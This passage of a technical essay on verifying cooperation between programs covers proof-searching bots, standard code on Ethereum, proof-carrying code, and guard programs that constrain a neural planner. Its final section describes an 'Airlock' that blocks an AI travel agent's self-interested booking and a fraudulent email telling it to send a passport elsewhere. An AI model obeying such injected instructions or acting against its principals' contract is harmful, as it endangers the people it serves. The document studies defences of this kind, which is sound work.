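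Automatic methods settled all but 13 of the 181 million machines, so most programs of this size are easy to analyze with the right tools. The other 13 all run forever, but each needed its own proof. One enters a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. The Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long, even though the machine can be written in about 34 characters.

With six states, the table has only two more instructions, but the problem is still open. About 33 billion machines remain after the same kind of reduction. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page listed 1,303 undecided machines on October 30, 2026, or 608 if equivalent machines count once. Running the machines isn't enough to decide them all. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that one contributor broke the record for the longest six-state run in June 2025 and broke it again nine days later. The first of these runs takes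 more steps than a tower of 11 million tens, each the exponent of the one below it.

Antihydra, one of the undecided machines, follows a rule that is easy to state. It starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It stops if the sequence ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Blanchard and colleagues cite an estimate that the chance of it stopping is about 1 in 10 to the power of 224 million, but nobody had proved that it never stops.

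A player could turn this into a program of a few lines that applies the rule 10¹⁰⁰ times, defects if the odd numbers ever get too far ahead, and otherwise cooperates. The program would almost certainly cooperate, but no computer could run it to the end. A proof-searching cooperator would defect against it unless it found a proof that the program cooperates.

### Long programs that are easy to analyze

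A program could have a million entries, each containing the text of one possible opponent and the action to take against it, followed by a final instruction to defect against everyone else. To learn how the program will treat it, an opponent only has to look up its own text, which takes about 20 comparisons if the entries are in alphabetical order. The opponent also has to make one pass through the file to check that it contains nothing but the entries and the final instruction.

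The lookup table that won Harper and colleagues' tournament is a smaller example. With 64 entries, it is much longer than tit-for-tat. But to confirm that it never defects first, a reader only needs to check its opening moves and the entry for a history in which both players have always cooperated.

Code is often short because it leaves more work for the computer to do at run time. A loop that repeats a calculation a thousand times takes two lines, and a reader has to work out what the repetitions produce. A table of the results is longer, but it spares the reader that work.

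Code can also look easier to read than it is. Programmers have held contests to write code that seems innocent to a careful reader but does something else when it runs. Two variable names might differ only by one similar-looking character, or a line might depend on an obscure rule of the programming language. Code can also mislead readers by accident, as with the counter that Danny Champion's tournament entry never reset. Both people and language models can be misled this way when they judge code by reading it.

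A formal proof avoids this problem because it follows the rules of the language, whatever the code appears to do. But a person still has to check that it proves the right statement. In the busy beaver proof, the main statement and its definitions take up 121 of nearly 38,000 lines, and someone who trusts Coq needs to read only those.

### A short program that depends on a failed search

Duclaux and colleagues describe a short program that cooperates with the proof-searching cooperator, which may still be unable to prove it. They use the name CupodBot for the program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Another program, CupodTrollBot, defects against CupodBot and cooperates with everyone else:

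```
search for a proof of at most k characters that opponent is CupodBot
if the search succeeds:
    defect
else:
    cooperate
```

When CupodTrollBot meets the proof-searching cooperator, it searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot. This is false, so a sound proof system can't prove it. The search fails, and CupodTrollBot cooperates.

The proof-searching cooperator has to prove this within its own limit, which is also *k* characters. CupodTrollBot cooperates only because its search fails, so the proof has to show that no text of up to *k* characters proves the false statement. Checking the texts one by one would take far more than *k* characters. The argument in the previous paragraph is short, but it relies on the proof system being sound, and a system of this kind can't prove even its own consistency.

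If some other proof fits within the limit, both programs cooperate and get 3 points each. If none does, the proof-searching cooperator defects, so it gets 5 points and CupodTrollBot gets none.

The difficulty comes from how CupodTrollBot reaches its decision. An alternative version could compare its opponent's code with CupodBot's, defect if they match and cooperate otherwise. For large *k*, this version would behave the same way and be about as short, but an opponent would only have to show that the two texts differ to prove that it cooperates.

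It might seem that if a search with limit *k* fails, a proof of at most *k* characters could always establish what the program does as a result. Duclaux and colleagues show that this is false with a program called AntiBot, which does the opposite of what it proves about itself:

```
search for a proof of at most k characters that AntiBot defects against AntiBot
if the search succeeds:
    cooperate
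else:
    defect
```

The argument has three steps:

1. If the search succeeded, AntiBot would cooperate with itself, and the system would have proved a false statement. A sound system can't do that, so the search fails.
2. Since the search fails, AntiBot defects against itself.
3. If a proof of at most *k* characters could establish this, it would be exactly the proof that AntiBot was looking for, and the search would have succeeded. So there is no such proof.

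AntiBot's failed search therefore has no certificate within its own limit. This argument depends on AntiBot referring to itself, so it doesn't settle whether CupodTrollBot's failed search has a certificate within its own limit.

The answer for CupodTrollBot depends on an open problem in logic. Let Con(*n*) be the statement that no proof of at most *n* characters ends in a contradiction. A sound system can prove Con(*n*) for any particular *n*, because there are only finitely many texts to check, but the proof may be long. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if the proof-searching cooperator can find its proof about CupodTrollBot, then the system can prove Con(*n*), for an *n* just below *k*, in only slightly more than *k* characters. It is unknown whether the system has a proof that short.

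In *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, Pudlák (2016) reviews what logicians know about the length of these proofs. Harvey Friedman showed that a proof of Con(*n*) must have at least *n*ᵋ characters, for some ε above zero. For Peano Arithmetic, Pudlák had proved that some fixed power of *n* is enough. These bounds are too far apart to show whether a proof would fit. If *n* is a million, a proof of √*n* characters would be 1,000 characters long and fit easily, while a proof of *n*² characters would be a trillion characters long. In some other systems, the shortest proof is known to be at most a constant multiple of *n*, but even 2*n* characters would be too long here.

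Pudlák's upper bound suggests that the proof-searching cooperator could solve the problem by using a much higher limit than CupodTrollBot's, such as a large enough power of *k*. This would fail against a version of CupodTrollBot whose limit had also been raised enough.

The same difficulty arises with programs less contrived than CupodTrollBot. Duclaux and colleagues worked out the results of all 78 pairings among twelve programs, including each program's game against itself, and nine of the results depend on whether a proof about a failed search fits within the limit. One of the nine comes from the game between the proof-searching cooperator and DBot, which runs its opponent against an unconditional defector and then does the opposite of what the opponent did. DBot cooperates with the proof-searching cooperator, but the cooperator can prove this only by showing that its own search fails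 against the defector.

### Four ways to measure legibility

Line counts, branch counts, running time and proof length can give very different rankings of the same programs. The last column below refers to a proof that the program cooperates with one particular opponent.

| Program | Length | Branches | Running time | Proof of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count to a trillion, then cooperate | Two lines | One loop | A trillion steps | Short |
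| Look up the opponent in a table | A million entries | One per entry | At most one pass through the table | At least as long as the table, but routine |
| Apply Antihydra's rule 10¹⁰⁰ times, then decide | A few lines | One loop and a few tests | More than 10¹⁰⁰ steps | None known |
| CupodTrollBot | A few lines | One test | Exponential in *k* if it tries every text | May not fit in *k* characters |
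| CupodTrollBot with a text comparison instead of a search | Two lines | One test | One pass through the code | Short |

Lines are easy to count, but the number depends on the programming language and on where the author puts the line breaks. A program's length does set a minimum for the length of a formal proof about it, because the proof has to identify the program. In the system that Duclaux and colleagues use, a proof is always at least as long as the statement it proves, so a very long program can't have a very short proof. A short program can still need a very long proof.

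The number of cases a reader has to consider depends partly on how many branches a program has, but more on how they are arranged. A program that makes 20 yes-or-no tests in a row can have over a million paths through it, while one that returns an action as soon as one of its 20 tests succeeds has only 21.

A program's running time sets an approximate upper limit on the work needed to verify it, because a complete record of a run proves what the program did. Verification can take far less work, as with the program that counts to a trillion.

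The length of the shortest proof is the closest measure of legibility, and it applies to a particular property rather than to the whole program. It may be easy to prove that a program cooperates with one opponent and very hard to prove that it never exploits anyone. The measure also depends on the proof system and leaves out the work of finding the proof, which can take exponentially longer than checking it. Because no computable function of program length bounds proof length, a reader generally can't tell after a long, unsuccessful search whether a longer search would find a proof or none exists.

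### Working out the best reply

In a repeated game, an opponent that can predict a strategy's moves still has to work out its best response. Axelrod assumed this is easy against tit-for-tat. Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, showed that it is fairly easy against finite automata in general if the player knows which automata the others are using and the number of players is fixed. The time needed then grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

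One way to find the best reply to a single opponent in an endless game is to draw each of the opponent's states as a point and each move the player could make as an arrow to the state it leads to. The best reply follows the loop with the highest average payoff. Tit-for-tat's diagram has only three simple loops: steady cooperation, steady defection and alternation. Steady cooperation has the highest average payoff of the three.

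With more opponents, the player has to keep track of all their states at once. Ten opponents with ten states each can be in ten billion combinations of states. Gilboa found that the problem becomes hard when the number of players isn't fixed.

Uncertainty about a single opponent can make the problem hard too. *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games* (Ben-Porath, 1990) considers a player who knows only how likely the opponent is to use each of various automata. Finding a best reply is then hard, and so is checking whether a given automaton is one. Both tasks become manageable if the number of automata the opponent might be using is known in advance. This gives an agent a reason to show its code, since an opponent that has seen only its moves may have to consider many automata that would have made the same moves.

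In *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, Nachbar and Zame point out that every automaton has a best reply that is also an automaton, but finding that reply may take a Turing machine. For strategies more complex than automata, even a Turing machine may not be enough. In *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, Dargaj and Simonsen (2020) recount Knoblauch's proof that some programs for the endless Prisoner's Dilemma have a best reply that no program can play. Fortnow and Whang later found such a program that chooses each move in only polynomial time, and no program can play even a nearly optimal reply to it.

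A strategy of this kind treats the opponent's moves as answers to a series of questions about other programs, such as whether a given program, if it stops, will output zero or something else. The strategy runs those programs for longer and longer and punishes the opponent when it finds a wrong answer. An opponent could avoid all punishment by always answering correctly, but no program can answer every question correctly.

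## Can agreed standard code replace analysis?

Two agents can avoid analyzing each other if both run the same published program and each checks only that the other is running it. Somebody still has to verify once that two copies of the program cooperate, but nobody has to repeat that work for each new opponent.

### A check that needs no understanding

The check takes the least computation when the agents compare hashes. A hash is a short string of bytes that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Computing a hash takes one pass through the file, but others can reuse the result. If two agents have a trusted record of hashes, each only has to compare 32 bytes, however long their programs are.

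The closest real system is smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer digital assets on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). Developers usually write them in Solidity, and a compiler translates the source code into bytecode, the low-level instructions that the network runs. On Ethereum, the largest blockchain for smart contracts, anyone can read a contract's bytecode. A contract can also read the hash of another contract's bytecode, so it could run the copy-checking program's test itself.

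Much of this code is identical. *SCDBench* (Qin, Song and Gervais, 2026) took a random sample of a million Ethereum contracts and found only 37,653 distinct programs. *Characterizing Code Clones in the Ethereum Smart Contract Ecosystem* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2019) studied 10 million contracts and found that over 96% had duplicates. Many of the distinct programs also differ very little. *SkelOT* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 19,130 distinct programs from Base, a network compatible with Ethereum, and found that only 10,025 remained after ignoring constants such as owners' addresses and fee rates.

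These contracts are alike because developers build on shared libraries and code that others have already audited, and because some contracts automatically create large numbers of near-copies. The figures therefore show how readily people reuse standard code, but they aren't evidence that contracts check for copies before cooperating. Such checks could still be useful, because more than 99% of Ethereum's contracts have no verified source code, according to Qin and colleagues. Most readers therefore have only bytecode, which is hard to understand but easy to compare.

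### How exact matching breaks

Harmless differences other than an extra space can also break the copy-checking scheme. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of an author who writes "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate" instead of "if they are the same, cooperate; otherwise defect". The two versions follow the same rule, but when they meet, both defect and their owners get 1 point each instead of 3.

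A second standard also prevents cooperation between whole groups. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes a hypothetical second community that writes its own slightly different copy-checking program. Members of each community cooperate with one another but defect against members of the other community.

Ethereum contracts have this problem too. The Solidity compiler adds a fingerprint of the source files and compiler settings to the end of the bytecode. The contract's hash covers these bytes, although they are not meant to run. As Sourcify's *Matches* explains, renaming a variable changes only this fingerprint in the bytecode. The contract then has a different hash but works exactly as before.

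Two contracts with identical code can also differ, because a contract stores data, such as its owner's address, separately from its code. A constructor, which runs once at deployment, can set this data but isn't part of the bytecode that remains on the blockchain. Sourcify, an open-source service that checks published source code against deployed contracts, shows how someone could deploy a contract with one constructor and publish source code with another. Readers could then be wrong about who controls the contract. Programs in a program game don't have this problem, because they keep no data between games.

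### Normalizing the code

One fix is to convert both programs to a common form before comparing them. Sourcify does this by compiling the published source code and comparing the result with the deployed bytecode. If only the fingerprints at the end of the bytecode differ, it reports a match, and if those agree too, it reports an exact match.

The looser match tolerates harmless changes, but it also accepts source code with misleading comments or variable names. Ethereum's guide *Verifying smart contracts* warns that someone could even insert malicious code that the published source doesn't show. A checker that ignores part of a file must therefore ensure that this part can't affect what the program does. Ethereum bytecode has no firm boundary between instructions and data, so a program could try to jump into the bytes that Xie and colleagues' system removes. They made every such jump fail.

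Ignoring more differences between programs lets more of them match, but it can also hide the difference that matters. If a program returns 1 to cooperate and 0 to defect, ignoring constants makes a cooperator and a defector look the same. Xie and colleagues could ignore constants because they wanted to compile similar contracts together, and their system restores each contract's own values when it runs.

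No normalizer can always turn two programs that behave the same into the same text, because that would let us decide questions that Rice's theorem shows are undecidable. A perfect normalizer does exist for finite automata, because every automaton has a unique smallest equivalent, apart from the names of its states, and fast methods can find it.

This is one advantage of a restricted language, and some smart-contract tools accept restrictions to make code easier to analyze. Vyper, an alternative to Solidity, bans recursion and endless loops so that readers can work out a limit on the computation a call will need. Wallets, the software people use to approve transactions, can use files in the ERC-7730 format to describe a transaction in plain words. The format's designers ruled out a general-purpose programming language because wallets have to stay simple. Sourcify, which helps to develop the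 format, guesses that the format can handle perhaps 99% of cases.

Normalization still requires both players to adopt the same normalizer and trust that it preserves everything that matters. If one copy-checking program normalizes its opponent's code and the other compares exact texts, they defect against each other because they are different programs.

### Registries and shared delegates

Another fix is a registry of approved programs. Each agent looks up the hash of its opponent's program and cooperates if it is on the list. The list has to be outside the programs, because adding an entry to a list inside a program would change that program's own hash. New programs can then join without changes to the old ones, but everyone has to trust whoever maintains the list, since a single bad entry would let a defector exploit every member.

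The registry for ERC-7730 files separates listing from approval. Anyone can propose a file, and auditors sign statements that it describes a contract accurately. Each wallet chooses which auditors to trust, so the system doesn't depend on a single authority, but the wallet must check whether those auditors have withdrawn a statement. If agents in a program game used such a system and trusted different auditors, they could again fail to recognize each other.

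Verification services need similar trust. Sourcify points out that if someone hacked it, malicious contracts could appear as verified. Users can protect themselves by compiling the source code on their own machines, which takes a few seconds. But hardware wallets have too little memory for this, and a smart contract can read another contract's hash but can't run the Solidity compiler. Even a correct match only shows which source code belongs to a contract, so somebody still has to check whether that code does what its users want.

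The players can also delegate the decision to a shared third program. Suppose this program cooperates for both players if both have delegated to it, and defects for a player whose opponent has not. A player who does not delegate then gets at most 1 point if the other does, so it is an equilibrium for both to delegate. The rest of their code can differ completely, as long as the shared program can confirm that both have delegated.

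Ethereum's minimal proxies, contracts that pass every call on to another contract, show how easy standard code can be to check. They made up about 45% of Qin and colleagues' sample, or roughly 446,000 contracts, but there were only about 6,400 different versions. These differ only in the address of the contract they call, so a reader who knows the contract at that address knows what the proxy will do.

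With delegation, an error in the shared program affects everyone who uses it. Some larger proxies also let an administrator replace the contract they call. This changes the proxies' behavior but not their bytecode, so comparing hashes would not reveal the replacement. The players then have to trust both the author of the shared program and anyone who can replace it.

### Different programs that cooperate anyway

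A common standard would be unnecessary if well-designed cooperative programs recognized one another. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, tested this for four programs:

- the proof-searching cooperator;
- its variant that looks for a proof that if it cooperates, the opponent will too;
- PrudentBot, which cooperates if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent is likely enough to defect against an unconditional defector;
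- the simulation program that cooperates with a small probability, ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result.

He proved that any two of them cooperate and are in equilibrium, provided that ε and PrudentBot's second test meet certain conditions. The copy-checking program is not compatible with any of them.

The simulation program and the proof-searching cooperator use entirely different methods, but the argument that they cooperate is short:

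1. If the proof-searching cooperator cooperates, so does the simulation program, which either cooperates by chance or copies what it sees.
2. If there is a proof that the simulation program cooperates, the proof-searching cooperator finds it and cooperates.
3. Together, these imply that if there is a proof that the simulation program cooperates, then it does cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, so both programs cooperate.

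This argument ignores the limit on proof length, as Oesterheld does for simplicity.

If ε is too large, opponents can profit by defecting, because the simulation program often cooperates without simulating them. Oesterheld used a payoff of 4 for defecting against a cooperator, which limits ε to at most 2/3. With Axelrod's payoff of 5, the limit is 1/3, since above that an opponent gains by defecting occasionally.

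PrudentBot's second test also depends on ε. The simulation program defects against an unconditional defector with probability 1 − ε, so PrudentBot must not require a higher probability than that. If ε is 5% and PrudentBot requires 99%, PrudentBot defects. The simulation program then cooperates only 5% of the time, and with Axelrod's payoffs PrudentBot averages 1.2 points and the simulation program 0.95, instead of 3 each. Both programs were written to cooperate, but they fail because ε and PrudentBot's threshold are incompatible. Proof systems can cause similar failures. Filan noted that a program may find it hard to prove things about an opponent that reasons in a stronger system.

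Programs that simulate each other also can't always support the outcomes that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that they can support such an outcome, for any number of players, if all the programs receive the same sequence of random numbers and each player gets strictly more than the others could limit that player to. Without shared random numbers, simulation can fail to support cooperation in games with three players.

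In the paper's example game, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects can take 14, unless the other two both hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9.

Suppose one pirate's program defects at random three quarters of the time. The other two programs simulate it using their own random numbers, so each simulation shows a defection at most three quarters of the time. The results are independent of each other and of what the pirate actually does. Both programs therefore hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, and the defector averages 10.75 pieces. Punishing the defector by defecting works no better, because it still averages about 10.66 pieces. With shared random numbers, the other two could hire lawyers in exactly the same cases.

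Simulation works without shared random numbers if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. Oesterheld's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition because each player in effect chooses between giving the other player 3 points and keeping 1. In other games, the players may need to agree on a source of random numbers and on the cutoff that ends the simulations. Oesterheld told Filan that programs with different cutoffs still stop, but that their behavior is harder to predict.

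### Bargaining over the standard

Players who want a standard may still disagree about which one to use. Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent can trade only if they run the same standard program, and standards A and B divide the gains differently. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a game with the payoffs below, which list the buyer's points first.

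| | Seller uses A | Seller uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer uses A** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Buyer uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Either standard is stable once both sides use it, and neither standard is better for both sides. The buyer can defend A because it produces the higher total, 5 points instead of 4. The seller can defend B because it gives the worse-off side 2 points instead of 1. Maximizing the product of the two payoffs, a third principle, would mean choosing between A and B by a coin toss that both sides can see, which gives the buyer 3 points on average and the seller 1.5. If each side commits to the standard it considers fair, both may get nothing.

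The buyer and seller would also do badly if each chose at random without a shared coin. In the equilibrium where they do this, the buyer chooses A two thirds of the time and the seller one third, so they match only four times out of nine. The buyer averages 1.33 points and the seller 0.67, less than either would get under the standard it likes less.

If the payoffs were 3 and 2 under one standard and 2 and 3 under the other, a fair coin would be the obvious compromise, because the two sides' positions would be equivalent. Agreement is easier still in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since mutual cooperation treats both players alike. But the game also allows unequal standards, such as one Oesterheld described to Filan in which one player always cooperates and the other does so 60% of the time. With Axelrod's payoffs, they would average 1.8 and 3.8 points respectively, and the first player would still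 prefer this to mutual defection.

Reading each other's code doesn't settle such disputes, because the players commit to their programs before the programs read anything. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants schedule a meeting. Each owner prefers a different slot, worth 3 points to that owner and 1 to the other. A program could demand its owner's favorite slot but give way to an opponent that insists unconditionally. If each owner expects the other to submit a program that gives way like this, each does best to submit one that insists, and the meeting never takes place.

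Their remedy is a program that can renegotiate, which contains an ordinary default program and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones. When two such programs meet, they compute the outcome their defaults would produce. If both rules replace it with the same better outcome, the programs play that one instead. In the scheduling example, they could fall back on a third slot worth 1 point to each owner.

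DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players always prefer to be able to renegotiate if they are certain that nobody will punish it and they favor renegotiation when their expected payoff is the same either way. Under similar assumptions, each player is guaranteed at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the trading example, this modest guarantee is 2 points for the buyer and 1 for the seller, provided the players can use lotteries. The programs also have to recognize each other's renegotiation code, which the paper assumes they can do by checking it against a template. The players therefore still need a common format, but they can choose different defaults.

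An agent can also accept more than one standard. Stastny and colleagues found that learning agents cooperated more in such games when they could follow several standards of fairness. But this flexibility can be exploited. If the buyer's program accepts both A and B and the seller's accepts only B, both will use B, and the buyer will get 2 points instead of 4.

### Outsiders and lock-in

Even a fair standard excludes agents that don't use it. Suppose everyone in a large population runs one of two copy-checking programs and plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with random partners. A player earns 3 points against a copy of its own program and 1 point against the other program, so if a share *p* of the population uses its program, it averages 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, points. When 90% use the standard program, they average 2.8 points and everyone else averages 1.2. If the code is public, unlike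 the Southampton team's secret handshake, outsiders can join by copying it, but they have to accept whatever terms it contains.

This advantage can keep a worse standard in place. Suppose the old program has a flaw that costs each user half a point per game, and a new program fixes it. When 90% of the population uses the old program, its users still average 2.3 points, so nobody gains by switching alone. The new program does better only once more than 37.5% of the population uses it.

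Copying code can also spread its flaws. In a study by He and colleagues, about 9.7% of similar pairs of Ethereum contracts had exactly the same vulnerabilities, which the researchers assume came from copying. *Checking Smart Contracts with Structural Code Embedding* (2020) notes that old versions of a contract stay on the blockchain even after its creator writes a new one. Publishing a corrected version therefore doesn't repair the existing copies.

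Code is easier to change when people agree on less of it. ERC-20, Ethereum's most familiar token standard, specifies the functions a token contract must offer but not the code behind them. The same study found code for it in 15,514 of 22,725 contracts, about 68%. Software written for one ERC-20 token can work with others, even if their code is different. But a "transfer" function can take a hidden fee or block certain users, so anyone who wants to know what a contract will do still has to analyze its code or trust someone who has.

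## Can a complex agent certify that it will cooperate?

A program's designer usually knows why it behaves as it does, and can help the reader by sending that reasoning along with the code as a formal proof. A certificate is a proof or attestation that comes with a program and can be checked more easily than the receiver could analyze the program itself. With a good certificate, a complicated agent could win the cooperation of partners that could never understand it.

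### Proof-carrying code

The idea comes from operating systems. The kernel, the core of an operating system, has access to all of the computer's memory, so running a stranger's code inside it is dangerous. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed a solution called proof-carrying code, which has four steps:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. It sets out what a program may do, what the program can take for granted when it starts, and which axioms a proof may use.
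2. The sender works out from its code the statement that must be true for the code to obey the policy. It finds a formal proof of this statement and attaches the proof to the code.
3. The receiver works out the same statement from the code it has received, and checks that the attached proof proves it.
4. If the proof is valid, the receiver runs the code without monitoring it any further. Otherwise it rejects the code.

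In Necula and Lee's simplest example, the kernel keeps a tag and a data word for each user. A user's program may read both, but it may change the data only if the tag is not zero. They wrote a program of seven instructions that adds 1 to the data when the tag allows it. To find the statement to prove, the kernel goes through the code from the last instruction to the first. Every read from memory adds the condition that the program may read that address, and every write adds the condition that it may write there. A branch makes the conditions after it depend on its test. The resulting statement is that the program may read the tag and the data, and may write the data if the tag is not zero. This follows from the policy in a few steps, and the kernel took 1.4 milliseconds to check the proof.

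Because the kernel itself derives the statement to be proved, a sender can't substitute a proof of something easier. If someone alters the code in transit, the statement usually changes and the proof no longer establishes it. If the proof is still valid, the altered code is safe too. As Necula explained the following year in *Proof-Carrying Code*, a digital signature gives weaker assurance because it only identifies who produced the code, and even trustworthy people make mistakes.

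Necula and Lee tested the method on four packet filters, small programs that decide which incoming network data an application wants to see.

| Filter accepts | Instructions | Size of code and proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| Packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
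| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times as long as checking it. The usual method checks every memory access while the filter runs. After 1,200 packets, avoiding those checks had saved as much time as it took to check the last filter's proof. That was a little over a second of traffic on the busy network that was recorded. The proofs were about three times as large as the code, but *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java* describes a later system in which they were only 10–40% of the code's size.

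### Who pays for the proof

In a program game, the receiver's policy could require that the other program cooperate with it. The proof-searching cooperator already requires a proof of this, but it has to find the proof itself. A program that checks a supplied certificate avoids that search and is no easier to exploit, because it still cooperates only when the proof is valid.

Certificates shift the work of finding a proof to the agent that wants others to trust it. That agent can choose code it knows how to prove things about. If the proof doesn't depend on the partner, the agent has to find it only once, however many partners check it. With a certificate, a partner with little computing power can verify a much more complex agent, as long as the proof is short.

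Necula and Lee also noted that a sender that has trouble proving its code safe can add run-time checks that make the proof easier. An agent can do something similar with its whole decision process.

### A planner behind a guard

Suppose an agent plans its moves with a large neural network, and nobody knows how to prove anything about the network's behavior. This network, the planner, can only propose a move. Another program, the guard, controls the memory cell that determines what the agent does.

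```
if partner's certificate passes the check:
    action = cooperate
else:
    action = planner's proposal
```

Apart from these lines, the guard contains only a proof checker, which took Necula and Lee about five pages of code. The agent's own certificate has to prove two claims:

- **Control:** no code outside the guard writes to the action cell or changes the guard.
- **Rule:** if the partner's certificate passes the check, the guard writes "cooperate", whatever the planner would propose.

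The control claim is about memory, like the claims that Necula and Lee proved. The proof shows that every instruction outside the guard that writes to memory writes somewhere else. Where this is hard to show, the owner can add a check before the instruction. The network's size matters less than one might expect because its billions of weights are data, and the code that uses them consists mostly of loops that multiply and add numbers. In a standard network, the cells these loops write to depend on the network's dimensions, not the values of its weights. The owner could therefore retrain the planner and keep the same certificate.

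The rule claim needs only a short argument. If the partner's certificate passes the check, the guard takes the first branch, which writes "cooperate" without consulting the planner, so this holds for every possible planner. If the guard ran the planner before checking the certificate, the proof would also have to show that the planner always stops. It also matters that the guard cooperates when a check succeeds. If it cooperated when a search failed, there might be no short proof of what it does.

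The certificate doesn't cover how the agent treats a partner without a valid certificate. If the planner cooperates with such a partner with probability *q*, a partner that drops its certificate and defects gets an average of 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* points. This exceeds the 3 points from mutual cooperation when *q* is above one half. So certified cooperation is an equilibrium only if the planner defects against uncertified partners at least half the time. A cautious designer could write "defect" into the guard's last line, but the agent would then lose whatever the planner's own judgment would have gained.

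### Certificates that depend on each other

The obvious definition of the guard's check is circular. Suppose agents A and B each have a guard that requires a certificate proving that the other agent will cooperate with its own agent. Each agent will then cooperate only if the other's certificate is valid. A could try to prove its cooperation by including a complete record of the check of B's certificate, but then A's certificate would have to be longer than B's. By the same reasoning, B's would have to be longer than A's, so these two certificates can't both exist.

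Economists face the same problem with contracts that depend on one another. Celik and Peters write in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* that several papers avoid an infinite regress by restricting the contracts players can write. In *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, Peters and Szentes (2012) let each contract depend on the other contracts' texts, encoded as numbers. Every text exists before anyone acts, so a contract can refer to another's text without first needing the other's decision.

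The guard can also use a syntactic condition, meaning one about the partner's text. It could require a proof that only a guard with the same text as its own controls the partner's action cell. Each agent can prove this about itself in advance, without knowing whom it will meet. When A and B meet, both certificates pass and both guards cooperate. A can't be exploited as long as its certificate arrives, because the guard that controls B's move will check it and cooperate.

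This is the copy-checking program's test applied only to the guard, so the planners can be completely different. The two sides still need to agree on the guard's text and could end up with incompatible standards, as they could with whole programs, but they have far less code to agree on.

Löb's theorem also allows the guards to differ. Each guard keeps the original condition, that some proof of at most *k* characters shows the partner cooperates, and uses the certificate only to choose which text to try first. The guard then makes the same decisions as the proof-searching cooperator, so there is a proof that both agents cooperate. By Critch's bounded version of the theorem, this proof fits within *k* characters if *k* is large enough. Whichever agent finds the proof can send it to the other.

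This approach has two drawbacks. The proof depends on the code of both guards, so an agent needs a new proof for each kind of guard it meets. The guard must also run a full proof search whenever no certificate arrives, although certificates are supposed to make that search unnecessary. If it defected instead, the existence of a proof would not guarantee its cooperation, and Löb's argument would fail unless the agents' code also guaranteed that the certificate would be delivered.

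A lemma by James Payor leads to a shorter proof. Let x be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates, and let □x again mean that x has a proof. Each agent cooperates if it has a proof of □x → x, that is, a proof that the group will cooperate if its cooperation is provable. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* calls such a group trustworthy. Since every agent follows this rule, the system can prove □(□x → x) → x. The rest of the argument, which *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* sets out, is short:

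1. x → (□x → x), which is true of any statement x.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because step 1 has a proof.
3. □x → x, from step 2 and the agents' rule.
4. □(□x → x), because step 3 has a proof.
5. x, from step 4 and the agents' rule.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* estimates that this approach is roughly three times as efficient as earlier ones that used Löb's theorem, measured by the length or complexity of the proofs.

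### A proof for every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system much like the guarded planner, built for AI agents that make bookings and payments or send documents. The guard is a program called the Airlock. The agent runs inside it and can act only through the tools that its contract allows. The Airlock carries out each action only if the agent supplies a valid proof that the action complies with the contract.

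In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. The contract caps spending at €2,000, requires every hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and lets the passport go only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the agency's €300 fee until the job is done. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no recorded rating, and when the agent requests one, the rating is 5, so the agent can't prove that the booking complies with the contract. Later, a fraudulent email tells the agent to send the passport to another address. The agent can't prove that this complies either, so the Airlock rejects the request. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the agency's self-interest or the fraud. Once the agent has booked three nights and the visa has arrived, it proves that the job is complete and collects the fee without needing the family's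 approval.

As in proof-carrying code, the checker derives the statement that the agent has to prove. Let D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) mean that an action with input *i*, starting from state *s*, could lead to state *s*′, and let C(*s*′) mean that *s*′ complies with the contract. The agent must prove that

for every *s*′, if D(*i*, *s*, *s*′), then C(*s*′).

The agent has to prove this for every compliant starting state that fits what it can see. Suppose it has already committed €1,500. It can prove that a booking with a maximum charge of €400 stays within the budget, but not one with a maximum of €600. The agent must also prove that D allows at least one outcome for the action. Otherwise, the condition would be trivially true of any action that the model doesn't cover.

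The situation can change while the agent looks for a proof and the Airlock checks it, so the agent proves that its action will still comply after up to a stated number of the Airlock's control steps. If more steps have passed when the check finishes, the Airlock doesn't carry out the action.

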